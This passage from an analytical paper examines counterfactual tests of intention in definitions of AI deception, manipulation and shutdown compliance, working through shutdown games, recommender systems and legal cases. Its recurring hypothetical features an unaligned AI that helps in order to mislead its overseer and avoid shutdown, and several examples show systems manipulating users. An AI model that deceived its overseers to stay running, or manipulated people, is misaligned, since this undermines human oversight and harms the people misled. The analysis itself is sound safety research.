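An AI can try to deceive and fail. Suppose the human already knows that the AI is unaligned and will shut it down, but the AI doesn't know this and helps in order to stay on. This isn't deception under Ward and colleagues' definition, because the human has no false belief, but the attempt is deception under Apollo's. The test can still identify the AI's intention if it uses the AI's own model, in which helping keeps it running. This fits another of Ashton's requirements, that intent should not depend on success.

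A 2023 survey by Park et al., also titled *AI Deception*, makes deception depend more on success. Its definition requires a system to cause false beliefs systematically, as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, but does not strictly require the system to have the goal of producing them. Apollo Research also drew on this definition, but changed causing a false belief to attempting to cause one.

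Apollo also uses strategic deception to define deceptive alignment, in which an AI has goals its designers did not intend and deceives strategically to achieve them. A mistake about intention would therefore affect that definition too.

### What "as if" means in accounts of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation need not involve false beliefs. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can manipulate you by telling you about real, recent crashes.

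Incentives are the easiest of Carroll and colleagues' four axes to locate in a causal model. Informally, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. Carroll and colleagues propose to measure this with instrumental control incentives, which an agent has on a variable if the agent's expected utility depends on how its decision influences that variable. In the graph, this requires a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility.

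Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people are aware of it and agree to it, and coercion if they are aware of it but do not agree. Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. Harm is hard to assess because people disagree about what counts as harmful. For example, changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, which some people consider harmless and others think overrides a person's own deliberation.

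For intent, Carroll and colleagues require that the system "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that they make no claims about an AI's mind or moral status. This helps explain what they mean by a system that acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, a phrase Ward and colleagues find unclear. The phrase seems to mean that the system reliably behaves as a planner with that incentive would, whatever happens inside it. Carroll and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on when a system can be understood in this way.

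They warn that a definition without intent could count a system as manipulative because it once behaved in a covert and harmful way while trying random actions during training.

### Replacing "as if" with the test

Suppose a recommender system shows its users either angry posts or balanced ones, and earns 1 for each post a user reads. Angry posts make users angry. In one version, anger keeps people reading. A user who sees angry posts reads 1 now and 5 later, while a user who sees balanced posts reads 2 now and 2 later. In the other version, angry posts are more popular, but anger doesn't affect later reading. A user reads 4 posts now if they are angry or 2 if they are balanced, and 2 later in either case.

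| | Angry posts | Balanced posts | Balanced posts, with the user angry anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger keeps users reading | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Angry posts are popular | 6 | 4 | 4 |

In both versions, the system shows angry posts and the users get angry. If anger keeps users reading, guaranteeing the anger makes balanced posts worth 7, compared with 6 for angry posts, so the system intends to make its users angry. If angry posts are simply popular, the guarantee changes nothing, and the anger is a side effect.

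An observer who saw only the posts and the angry users might say that either system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to anger people. Carroll and colleagues suggest using Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work to make intent precise, but they cite its definition of an intended action, which requires that no alternative be better. Showing angry posts is the best action available to both systems, so both intend to show them. Only the test for intended outcomes identifies a system that shows them in order to anger people.

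Checking for an instrumental control incentive would give the same result in this example, because the user's mood affects the system's reward only if anger keeps people reading. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph contains the kind of path that such an incentive requires. The graph alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a system acts on an incentive or merely has it.

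The behavioural version of the test can distinguish a system that angers users by chance from one that does so intentionally. It ignores utilities and checks whether a system changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. Suppose anger keeps users reading. A system that still chooses posts at random would continue to do so if its users were going to be angry anyway, so it does not intend to anger them. If a trained system switched from angry posts to balanced ones under the same guarantee, that would show it had chosen the angry posts in order to anger users. The version based on utilities is less suitable for the random system because it assumes that the system chose its policy for the utility it would bring.

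Carroll and colleagues suggest a related experiment, which is to change a system's environment and see whether it adapts in a way that maintains or increases its influence on a person. If it does, they argue, the influence seems to result from planning. The evidence in this experiment is behaviour that persists in new forms when obstructed, whereas in the counterfactual test it is behaviour that stops once it is no longer needed.

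Manipulation still has to be judged on the other axes as well as by this test. A tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises intends to change what students believe, which it must do to be useful. Carroll and colleagues object to classifying all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers do, because almost every AI system influences its users and people can consent to this, for example by asking a recommender to get them interested in mathematics.

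### Which outcome a manipulator must intend

Definitions of manipulation that mention intention differ in which outcome the system must intend. In a post on reward hacking (scoring well on an objective without doing the intended task), Ward, Everitt and colleagues cite a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. They infer that an agent that does not try to influence a user's preferences has no intent and so does not manipulate the user. This definition requires the system to intend the influence but leaves open whether it must also intend the user not to notice.

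*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) identifies three components of manipulation: an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to change it, and the manipulator's belief that they could deny having done so. The intended outcome is again the decision.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation more strictly, as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. A recommender that makes people angry to keep them reading might not meet this definition. If anger keeps them reading by stopping them from thinking, the system intends that effect as a means to its reward. If anger only makes the topic more interesting to them, any effect on their reasoning is a side effect. To apply the test, the modeller would have to include a variable for whether the user is reasoning, and know how that variable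 affects what the user reads.

The test might seem irrelevant to the philosophical view that manipulation can be unintentional. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) presents one version of this view, in which influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective but is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person.

The test could help apply this criterion. Suppose a sales chatbot can persuade six customers in ten with an emotional appeal, or four in ten with an accurate product comparison. It earns 1 per sale and makes the emotional appeal. If the same customers were going to buy anyway, the comparison would be at least as good for the chatbot, so it aims to be effective. Guaranteeing that the customers learned the relevant reasons would not affect its earnings, so revealing reasons was not part of its aim. On this criterion, the chatbot manipulates its customers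 without intending to deceive or harm them. This approach would use the test twice, and an error in either use could change the conclusion.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. It adds that manipulators often act covertly and obscure their intentions, but its definition does not require a particular intention.

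### Intending to influence the shutdown instruction

As Carey and Everitt quote them, Soares and co-authors list four things that a corrigible system must do at a minimum:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tell the programmers
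- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems

Only the ban on manipulation and deception refers to what the system is trying to do. The other requirements concern what it does or tends to do, and an observer could check them without knowing its reasons. Carey and Everitt point out that Soares and co-authors used incentives instead of attempts in their formal requirements. Carey and Everitt's own definition, shutdown instructability, uses neither incentives nor attempts.

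One can still work out an intention-based definition of shutdown compliance. In Carey and Everitt's model, a variable H represents the human's instruction. On the simplest reading, an AI complies with shutdown if it does not intend to influence H. Under the test, this means that the AI would not intentionally cause the human to give, or not to give, the shutdown instruction in any setting.

This reading is a reconstruction, and Carey and Everitt do not propose it as a definition. They come closest to it when they review "indifference" methods, which change an AI's objective so that the AI gains nothing by influencing the instruction. They say these methods remove "the intent to influence the instruction", and cite Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner for the concept of intent.

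In the shutdown game, the human's choice T is both the instruction and the shutdown. An unaligned AI that always helps intends T = 1, so it does not comply. An AI that follows the honest policy complies, at least compared with the policy of always helping. Always helping would earn it more even with no outcome guaranteed, so no guaranteed outcome can be its reason for being honest.

The reconstruction is too weak in one respect. An AI that never tries to influence the instruction, but ignores it when it comes, would pass. So would the coffee robot if it resisted only after someone had told it to stop. To cover these cases, one could also apply the test to the shutdown itself, or separately require the AI to obey the instruction.

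The reconstruction is too strong in another respect. Suppose an AI has a fault a quarter of the time. It gets 1 for running without a fault, −5 for running with one and 0 for being off. The human shuts it down only if it reports a fault. The AI averages 0.75 if it reports every fault and −0.5 if it never does. If the human were certain to shut it down whenever it had a fault, even without a report, never reporting would also average 0.75. The AI therefore intends its report to bring about the instruction to shut down, which counts against it under the reconstruction. Yet Soares and co-authors want a corrigible system to tell its programmers when a safety measure breaks.

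The AI in the shutdown game seems to act wrongly because it keeps itself on by misleading the human. If a rule forbade only the intention to prevent a shutdown instruction, an AI would also fail if, to keep running, it truthfully showed a worried operator that a suspected fault did not exist.

Under a narrower reconstruction, which follows the wording of Soares and co-authors more closely, the AI must not attempt to deceive or manipulate its overseers about whether to shut it down. This allows honest reports and reassurance. The reconstruction uses the test only through the definitions of deception and manipulation, so its verdicts depend on how those definitions specify the outcome the agent must intend. Because it bans attempts, it would need a definition of deception like Apollo's, which doesn't require the overseers to end up with a false belief.

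### Where each definition uses the test

The conditions in the table's last column do not use the test for intention. Each definition requires all its conditions to hold, so these may still exclude a case where the test wrongly detects an intention, but they cannot correct for an intention the test misses.

| Definition | Clause that uses the test | Outcome the agent must intend | Other conditions |
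|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (Ward and colleagues, 2023) | "Intends to bring about" | The target's decision | The target has a false belief that the signaller does not share |
| Strategic deception (Apollo Research) | "Attempting", "in order to" | A false belief, as a means to some further outcome | The attempt is systematic |
| Manipulation as intentional and covert influence (Ward and colleagues) | "Intentional" | Influence on the person | Covertness |
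| Harmful manipulation (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*) | "Deliberately" | Circumventing or weakening the person's capacity to reason | The system influences the person's decisions |
| Corrigibility (Soares and co-authors) | "Attempt to manipulate or deceive" | Whatever deception and manipulation require | Tolerating correction, repairing safety measures, preserving control |
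| Shutdown compliance (broad reconstruction) | "Does not intend to influence" | None: the AI must not intend any value of the shutdown instruction | Obedience, if added |
| Shutdown instructability (Carey and Everitt) | None | None | Conditions on behaviour and its consequences |

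## Side effects: misleading people without aiming to

The counterfactual test is designed to exclude side effects. This is often the right result, but it also means an AI can knowingly mislead a person without counting as deceiving them.

### How the test leaves out side effects

Suppose Bob values the insurance payment at 10 and his garage at 3. Setting the fire gains him 7, and leaving the garage alone gains him 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would gain him 10, so he would not set the fire. He therefore intends to get the payment. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car, leaving the garage alone would still gain him 0, so he would still set the fire. He therefore does not intend to destroy the car, although he knows the fire will reach it.

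In this version, the causal graph alone shows that Bob does not intend the loss of Alice's car, because no arrows lead from the car to his utility. The result is the same if Bob likes Alice and the loss of her car lowers his utility by 1. Setting the fire then gives him a utility of 6. Guaranteeing the loss of the car would only lower his utility from not setting the fire, to −1, so he would still set it.

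An unintended outcome can also be one value of a variable that the agent does intend to affect. In Ward and colleagues' robotic surgeon example, the robot intends to affect whether its patient lives but does not intend the patient's death, even if most of its patients die, because the test does not depend on how likely an outcome is.

In the usual version of the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people to a side track, where it will kill one man. If each death lowers the bystander's score by 1, pulling the lever scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. If the five were going to survive anyway, doing nothing would score 0, which is better than −1, so the bystander who pulls the lever intends to save them. If the man were going to die anyway, doing nothing would score −6, which is still worse than −1, so the bystander does not intend to kill him.

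In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, so they survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley. If the trolley were going to hit him anyway, the bystander would get −1 whether or not he pulled the lever. So the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man. Whether he also intends the man's death is a further question, known as the closeness problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people typically find pulling the lever less permissible in the loop version, so the test picks up a difference that seems to matter to people.

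### An AI that does not mind being shut down

In a variant of the shutdown game, the AI's utility is D alone instead of V·D + 10·T. The AI gains 1 for helping and loses 1 for not helping, whether or not it is aligned, and it gains nothing by staying on. The human has the same payoffs as before and still runs the AI if it helps.

Always helping is still the AI's best policy, so the human still runs every AI. The two conditions about belief depend only on behaviour, and nobody's behaviour has changed, so an unaligned AI still meets both.

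The intention condition gives a different result. The honest policy of helping only when aligned now gives the AI an average utility of 0, compared with 1 for always helping. That average would still be 0 if the human were guaranteed to let an unaligned AI run, or to make any other decision, because the human's decision no longer affects the AI's utility.

| When the AI is unaligned | AI's utility is V·D + 10·T | AI's utility is D |
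|---|---|---|
| AI's action | Helps | Helps |
| Human's decision | Lets it run | Lets it run |
| Human's belief that it is aligned | False | False |
| Human's payoff | −1 | −1 |
| Average for always helping | 10 | 1 |
| Average for the honest policy, with T = 1 guaranteed if unaligned | 11 | 0 |
| AI intends to stay on | Yes | No |
| Deception | Yes | No |
| Manipulation, as intentional and covert influence | Yes, if covert | No |
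| Shutdown compliance, broad reconstruction | Fails | Passes |

Because the AI does not intend the human's decision, it no longer deceives or manipulates them, and it now passes the broad reconstruction of shutdown compliance.

Adding a variable for the human's belief would not change these results. The AI gains nothing from the false belief, so it does not intend the belief either, and the case also falls outside Apollo Research's definition of strategic deception. The narrower reconstruction of shutdown compliance forbids attempts to deceive or manipulate overseers, and there is no such attempt here. By contrast, the incentive-based definition that Ward and colleagues proposed in 2022 does count misleading someone as deception when it is a side effect.

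### A seller who tells the truth

The 2023 definition of deception can also be wrong in the opposite way, because it requires the signaller to intend the target's decision and the target to have a false belief, but doesn't require any connection between the two.

In a hypothetical market, nine products in ten are local, but a shopper cannot tell which. With a discount, she gains 1 by buying a local product and loses 2 by buying an imported one. At full price, either purchase would be worth 2 less to her. A seller has an imported product with a genuine discount, which the manufacturer pays for. He can announce the discount or not, and he earns 1 from a sale either way.

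If he announces the discount, she expects to gain 0.7 on average and buys the product. If he keeps quiet, she expects to lose 1.3 and walks away. The three conditions then apply as follows:

- Intention: keeping quiet earns the seller 0, but it would earn him 1, as much as announcing the discount, if she were going to buy anyway. He therefore intends her to buy.
- False belief: she would buy if she knew the product was local and would not if she knew it was imported. Since she buys, she believes that it is local, which is false.
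- Disbelief: the seller would announce the discount wherever the product came from, so he does not believe that it is local.

By this definition, the seller deceives her, even though the only thing he told her was true and she was wrong about the product before he spoke. Carson's account, which the definition is meant to formalise, requires a deceiver to cause the false belief, so failing to correct her is not deception, even if he should have corrected her.

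Ward and colleagues explain the second condition as meaning that the target is "in fact caused" to have a false belief, but the condition itself requires only that the target has one. The later version by Sahbane and colleagues does not exempt the seller either, because he intentionally causes the shopper's decision.

The English tort of deceit handles this better. As Ashton (2021) summarises it in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, the defendant must present as fact something they know is false, intending the other person to act on it, and that person must then do so to their detriment. The tort also refers to the other person's action instead of their belief, but the seller is not liable because his announcement was true. It seems a definition can refer to the decision without making this mistake if it connects the falsehood to something the deceiver did.

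Requiring the signaller to cause the false belief does not fix the definition, because of how it defines belief. If the seller keeps quiet, the shopper walks away whether the product is local or imported, so she counts as having no belief about its origin. His announcement makes her behaviour depend on the origin, so it appears to create the belief.

A modeller can avoid this by adding a separate variable for what the shopper thinks. The announcement does not affect that variable, so the seller neither causes nor intends the shopper's mistake. This change does not address the indifferent AI, which causes a false belief without intending it.

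The seller's case causes less trouble for the other two concepts. He influences the shopper openly, so he does not manipulate her if manipulation must be covert. But the narrower reconstruction of shutdown compliance relies on a definition of deception, so using this definition would repeat the mistake. Suppose an operator already wrongly thinks that an AI is aligned, and the AI truthfully reports that its task is nearly finished so that the operator will let it keep running. Under this definition, the AI would have deceived the operator about its alignment.

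### Should side effects count?

One reason not to count side effects as deception is that an agent's aims help predict what it will do next. Suppose the human reverses their rule and runs only those AIs that do not help. An AI that wants to stay on will stop helping once it learns this, which raises its average from −10 to 10. The indifferent AI will keep helping and get shut down. The first AI might also jam its switch if it could, while the second has no reason to. An auditor who classified both as deceptive would miss these differences.

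Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner observe that people do not usually blame others for accidents, which is another reason not to count every misleading effect as deception. Otherwise, the submarine that honestly reported the minefield would deceive the other submarine whenever noise reversed its message.

However, the indifferent AI misleads the human every time it is unaligned, so it does not do so by accident in this sense. The human has the same false belief as in the original game and loses just as much, averaging 0 with either AI, compared with 1 if the AI were honest. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI's behaviour needs to know about this loss, whatever the AI was aiming at.

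Misleading people as a side effect may also be more common than aiming to mislead them. Ashton argues that, unless an algorithm is actively aiming to commit crimes, it is more likely to commit them as side effects, because it pursues a single objective and lacks common sense.

The argument from blame is weaker than it looks, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves measure blame without intention. In their theory, an agent is more blameworthy for an outcome the more likely its act made that outcome compared with an alternative, and less blameworthy if the alternative was more costly. By this measure, the bystander who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the man's death, although he did not intend it.

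By the same measure, each AI makes the human 50 percentage points more likely to run an unaligned AI than the honest policy would. If lost utility counts as a cost, the AI that wants to stay on is slightly less to blame, because honesty would lower its expected utility by 9 and the indifferent AI's by only 1. So the argument from prediction gives a good reason to distinguish the two AIs, but this theory of blame gives no reason to excuse the indifferent one.

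### Counting foreseen consequences

The same problem arises in criminal law. In an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. They do not want the passengers to die but know the deaths are virtually certain if the bomb explodes. Lawyers say the bomber has direct intent towards the payment and indirect, or oblique, intent towards the deaths.

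*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies a counterfactual test to this case. Planting the bomb earns the owner 100 from the insurance, minus some amount k for the passengers' deaths. Going shopping instead earns 1. If the payment were guaranteed whatever the owner did, shopping would earn 101 and the owner would choose it, so the owner intends to get the money. If the deaths were guaranteed, shopping would earn only 1 − k and the owner would still plant the bomb for 100 − k, so the owner does not intend the deaths.

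Courts do not accept "the death was only a side effect" as a defence to murder. Juries in England and Wales may find that a defendant intended to kill if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, distinguishes acting purposely from acting knowingly, which means being aware that a result is practically certain.

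One of Ashton's seven requirements for a definition of intent is that it should allow for indirectly intended side effects. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that theirs covers only direct intent. Ashton's proposed extension can be added to the counterfactual test. An agent that directly intends one outcome also indirectly intends a separate outcome if at least one of these holds:

- P(side effect, given the act) > C
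- P(side effect, given the act and the intended outcome) > C

The probabilities are the agent's own, and C is a threshold between 0 and 1. The second condition covers acts that will probably fail. If a bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive. But if the owner collects the insurance, the plane has exploded and the passengers are dead. Without this condition, the owner could excuse the deaths by having used an unreliable bomb.

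This extension covers the indifferent AI, which directly intends to get its reward for helping. If it always helps, the human is certain to let it run, so the AI indirectly intends that decision. It therefore meets all three conditions for deception when it is unaligned, but it does not deceive when it is aligned, because the human's belief is then true. These results are the same as for the AI that wants to stay on. The submarine still does not deceive anyone, because noise reverses only one honest message in ten.

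### What an indifferent system foresees

Ashton points out that to establish indirect intent, a court would need to know what an algorithm predicted would happen, but not its utility function. In principle, an algorithm's predictions are easier to inspect than a person's.

But some algorithms make no such predictions. In model-free reinforcement learning, Ashton's example, a system learns which actions earn reward without learning to predict their results. The indifferent AI has little reason to predict the human's decision, because that decision does not affect its reward. If it never learns to predict the decision, it does not foresee that it will mislead the human, and so it does not indirectly intend to. The extension might therefore fail to cover the systems it is most needed for.

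Watching the AI's behaviour would not reveal what it foresees. The behavioural version of the counterfactual test checks whether the AI changes its policy when someone guarantees an outcome. An AI that foresees a side effect but does not care about it behaves just like one that never considered it.

One could instead ask what a reasonable system would have foreseen. An English court took this approach to people in 1960, in *DPP v Smith*, by treating the natural consequences of an act as intended. The law soon abandoned it because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use such a standard, but to assign blame. For example, they would judge a doctor who did not read a drug's warnings by the probabilities the doctor would have assigned after reading them. An AI that fails this standard is closer to being negligent than to intending the result.

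### New false positives

The extension as written also covers outcomes that the agent did not bring about, because it does not require the act to make the side effect more likely. The shopper was already certain to think that the product was local, so the seller would indirectly intend her false belief, which would undo the repair that cleared him. To avoid this, a modeller would also have to require that the act caused the side effect. Even then, some results are odd. Ashton notes that someone who plants a bomb instead of going shopping indirectly intends not to go shopping.

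Other false positives are harder to remove. In the earlier example, a doctor tells a colleague that a test came back negative, knowing that the patient can hear and will take this as bad news. If the patient then cancels a holiday, as the doctor knew would happen, the doctor indirectly intended the cancellation. The patient has a false belief that the doctor does not share, so the definition classes this as deception. The table compares three versions of the intention condition, with the two belief conditions unchanged.

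| Case | Directly intends the decision | Directly intends the false belief | Directly or indirectly intends a false belief that it caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI that wants to stay on | Deception | Deception | Deception |
| Unaligned AI that is indifferent | No | No | Deception |
| Seller who announces a discount | Deception | No | No |
| Doctor whose patient overhears | No | No | Deception |
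| Submarine whose message noise reverses | No | No | No |

The indifferent AI gets the same result as the doctor in every column if it foresees the human's mistake. Both know what someone will wrongly conclude, and both are aiming at something else. No threshold can separate them if both are certain of the effect.

The threshold also gives ambiguous results for systems with many users. If one answer in a thousand misleads the person who reads it, a chatbot does not indirectly intend to mislead any particular user. But over ten thousand answers, it is more than 99.9% certain to mislead someone. Whether it indirectly intends to mislead then depends on how the outcome is defined, as "this user is misled" or "some user is misled". Ashton raises a similar problem about recklessness, where many small risks add up to a large one.

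Extending manipulation to include indirectly intended effects would cover a recommender system that shows angry posts because they are popular. If the system knows that the posts make users angry, it indirectly intends their anger, and this is manipulation if the users do not notice. That may be a welcome result, but a weather app would also be manipulating people if it accurately forecast rain knowing that gloomy forecasts lower their mood and lead them to order more takeaway food, since few of them notice the connection.

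The extension causes the most problems for the broad reconstruction of shutdown compliance. A translation program that works well makes it almost certain that its operators will leave it on, and a program that reports a dangerous fault makes it almost certain that its operators will turn it off. Both programs indirectly intend to influence the shutdown instruction, so both fail the definition. Any other system would also fail if its operators responded predictably to how well it worked.

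Definitions that use words such as "attempt" or "in order to" would still exclude side effects unless someone rewrote them, because a system does not attempt to bring about a side effect, even one it foresees. Apollo's definition of strategic deception would still not cover the indifferent AI, and neither would a ban on attempts to deceive programmers.

### Double effect and justification

The doctrine of double effect is one way to distinguish the doctor from the indifferent AI. Under this doctrine, causing harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end can be permissible, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The end must also be important enough to justify the harm. The doctrine fits the usual judgements about the trolley and the loop.

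Ashton applies the doctrine to surgeons, who often cause their patients great harm whether or not the operation succeeds. The harm counts as indirectly intended, or even directly intended if it is seen as a means, yet nobody thinks the surgeon should go to prison. The legal scholar J. C. Smith argues for a related exception, that a person cannot indirectly intend a result they are acting to avoid. In his example, a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury, because the fire would otherwise kill the child.

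The doctor has a good reason to speak to her colleague, and she can correct the patient's mistake a moment later. The indifferent AI has no comparable excuse, since its help does not benefit the human in the shutdown game and nobody corrects the human's mistake. Smith's exception might also cover a teacher who gives children a simplified account of the atom. She knows they will get some details wrong, but she is trying to leave them with fewer false beliefs than they had before.

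Whether an act was justified seems separate from whether it was deceptive. Someone who lies to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding has deceived him, though most people would say the lie was justified. If the definition of deception excluded justified acts, two auditors could agree on everything an AI had done and foreseen but disagree about whether it had deceived anyone, because they disagreed about whether its reasons were good enough.

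Criminal law can use a broad concept of intention partly because it has separate defences, such as necessity, for people who had good reason to act as they did. The definitions of deception and manipulation considered here have no such defences, so a developer who added indirect intent to them would also have to decide which foreseen effects to excuse.

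## Overdetermination: outcomes that would have happened anyway

The counterfactual test can also miss outcomes that an agent wants and brings about. If an outcome would have occurred whatever the agent did, guaranteeing it doesn't make the agent's alternative actions any better, so the test implies that the agent acted for some other reason.

### Suzy and Billy

In the earlier example, Suzy shatters a bottle that Billy would have shattered if she had not. The law usually tests for causation by asking whether the outcome would have occurred but for the act. Her throw fails this test, even though her rock broke the bottle and Billy never threw.

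Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that deals with such cases. In the version that Halpern (2015) proposes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- the event and the outcome both happened
- changing the event would have prevented the outcome, with some other variables (possibly none) frozen at their actual values
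- no smaller part of the event meets these conditions

The last condition excludes irrelevant additions, like the minimality condition in the intention test.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this definition to Suzy. Billy did not throw, so they hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy does not throw either. Because the bottle then survives, her throw is an actual cause.

When both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, the model needs variables for more than the throws and the bottle. *Causes and Explanations*, an early paper by Halpern and Pearl, points out that the model otherwise cannot distinguish this case from one in which both rocks hit together. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hits, so that we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, even though he threw it.

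### What the intention test leaves out

Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it, knowing that Billy would have thrown and broken it if she had not. She gains 10 if the bottle breaks and 3 from the fun of throwing, so throwing is worth 13 to her and not throwing is worth 10. If she were going to have her fun anyway, not throwing would also be worth 13, so she intends to have fun. If the bottle were guaranteed to break, not throwing would still be worth only 10, so by this test she does not intend to break it, even though she wants it broken and breaks it.

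Ward and colleagues claim in their Theorem 7 that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Their definition of actual cause allows freezing variables, but their proof doesn't freeze any. They argue that the outcome must differ between the agent's policy and the reference policy, because otherwise guaranteeing it would be superfluous. If this argument holds, it establishes the stronger claim that agents intend only outcomes for which their decision is a but-for cause.

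Corollary 8 depends on this stronger claim. Under the corollary, an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in any setting where that outcome is the same under every policy. This does not follow from the theorem as worded, because Suzy's throw is an actual cause of an outcome that is the same whether or not she throws.

### A second system that vouches for the AI

The same problem can arise in the shutdown game. Suppose the AI gets a bonus of 3 for helping, and the model records this bonus in a separate variable. The human still runs the AI only if it helps. Always helping now gives the AI 13 on average, compared with 2.5 for helping only when aligned.

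Suppose a second system vouches for every AI that does not help and no others. The human trusts this system and runs an AI if it helps or is vouched for. With the human's policy held fixed, always helping is still the AI's best policy and still averages 13. The table gives the averages for the policy of helping only when aligned. Each guarantee applies only when the AI is unaligned.

| Guarantee | Without the second system | With the second system in reserve |
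|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| AI stays on | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| AI gets the bonus | 4 | 14 |
| Both | 14 | 14 |

Without the second system, both guarantees are needed to raise the honest policy's value to 13, so an unaligned AI intends both to stay on and to get the bonus. With the second system in reserve, guaranteeing the bonus is enough, so the AI no longer intends to stay on. A different reference policy would not change this, because the AI now stays on no matter what it does.

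The AI still helps every time, so the second system never has to vouch for it. The human still runs every AI and wrongly believes that the unaligned ones are aligned. But an unaligned AI no longer deceives the human, because it does not intend the human's decision. It also does not manipulate the human, if manipulation must be intentional. And it passes the broad reconstruction of shutdown compliance, which it failed before. The change would not affect obedience as Carey and Everitt define it, which depends on what the AI does when given a shutdown instruction.

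These changes require the AI to know about the backup system. An AI that didn't know about it would still intend to stay on.

### Acting for another reason

The new verdicts are defensible. Without the bonus, honesty would be the better policy under the second system, with an average of 11 compared with 10 for always helping, so the AI would stop helping when it was unaligned. Wanting the bonus can therefore explain why it always helps, but wanting to stay on cannot, because it would stay on anyway. Similarly, if the bomber in the earlier example knew that Rufus was about to die of a heart attack, Sibella's death would be his only reason to plant the bomb.

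This defence seems right about why the AI chose its policy, but an auditor may also want to know what the AI is disposed to do. If someone removed both the bonus and the second system, the AI would still help when unaligned, but now in order to stay on. So it is still disposed to mislead people to avoid shutdown, even though it has no need to while the second system exists.

The defence is also hard to accept when two people do the same thing at once. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes two assassins who shoot someone simultaneously, each unaware of the other. It uses this case to question whether Suzy alone should be responsible for breaking the bottle when Billy throws too, and it holds both children equally responsible. Under the intention test, each assassin still intends to kill, because neither one's model includes the other.

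But suppose each assassin knows that the other will shoot and that either shot would be fatal. Each gains 10 from the death and 3 from a fee for shooting. The calculation is the same as Suzy's, so each intends to earn the fee but not to kill. Most people would say that both intended to kill.

### Backups that might fail

Agents are seldom certain that a backup will work. Suppose there is no bonus, and the second system works four times in five, but the AI cannot tell in advance whether it will. Always helping averages 10, while helping only when aligned averages 9, because an unaligned AI that doesn't help gets shut down one time in five.

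If the AI were guaranteed to stay on whenever it was unaligned and the second system failed, the honest policy would average 11. Extending the guarantee to settings where the second system works would add nothing, so the minimality condition excludes them. An unaligned AI therefore intends to stay on only in settings where the second system would have failed.

So if a thousand unaligned AIs help, about 200 of them deceive the human, even though all thousand have the same information, make the same choice and leave the human with the same false belief. The previous defence does not apply, because these AIs are not certain to stay on and have no other reason to help when unaligned.

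Distinguishing between settings is reasonable in the spy case, because a lost signal has no effect on the submarine. But the AI's help persuades the human in every setting, since the second system stays silent.

One way to avoid this is to judge the whole policy, as the program by Sahbane and colleagues does. The program counts a policy as deceptive if it is deceptive in even one setting. It would therefore report this AI's policy as deceptive however reliable the second system was, as long as the AI still had a reason to help when unaligned. This would be enough for a developer deciding whether to deploy the AI, but it would not show whether the AI had deceived a particular person.

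### Backups the agent would rather avoid

Corollary 8 does not always hold. One exception is a version of an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones had not used the poison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that if Black were certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death would be 0, because he could not have made it any less likely, but that he would still intend to kill Smith.

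Whether the test gives the same result depends on how Jones feels about shooting. Suppose he gains 10 from Smith's death but loses 4 if he has to shoot him. Poisoning Smith is then worth 10, and not poisoning him is worth 6, because Black would persuade Jones to shoot him instead. If only Smith's death were guaranteed, not poisoning him would still be worth 6, because Jones would still shoot. If Jones were only guaranteed not to shoot, it would be worth 0, because Smith would live. With both guarantees, it would be worth 10, the same as poisoning him. Jones therefore intends both to kill Smith and to avoid shooting him.

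Smith dies whatever Jones does, so Corollary 8 implies that Jones does not intend Smith's death. The proof omits the effect that one guarantee can have on another. If Jones is guaranteed not to shoot, Smith's death is no longer certain, so guaranteeing the death is no longer redundant. The corollary holds if the other guarantees in the set leave the outcome unchanged, as they do in the shutdown game with the bonus.

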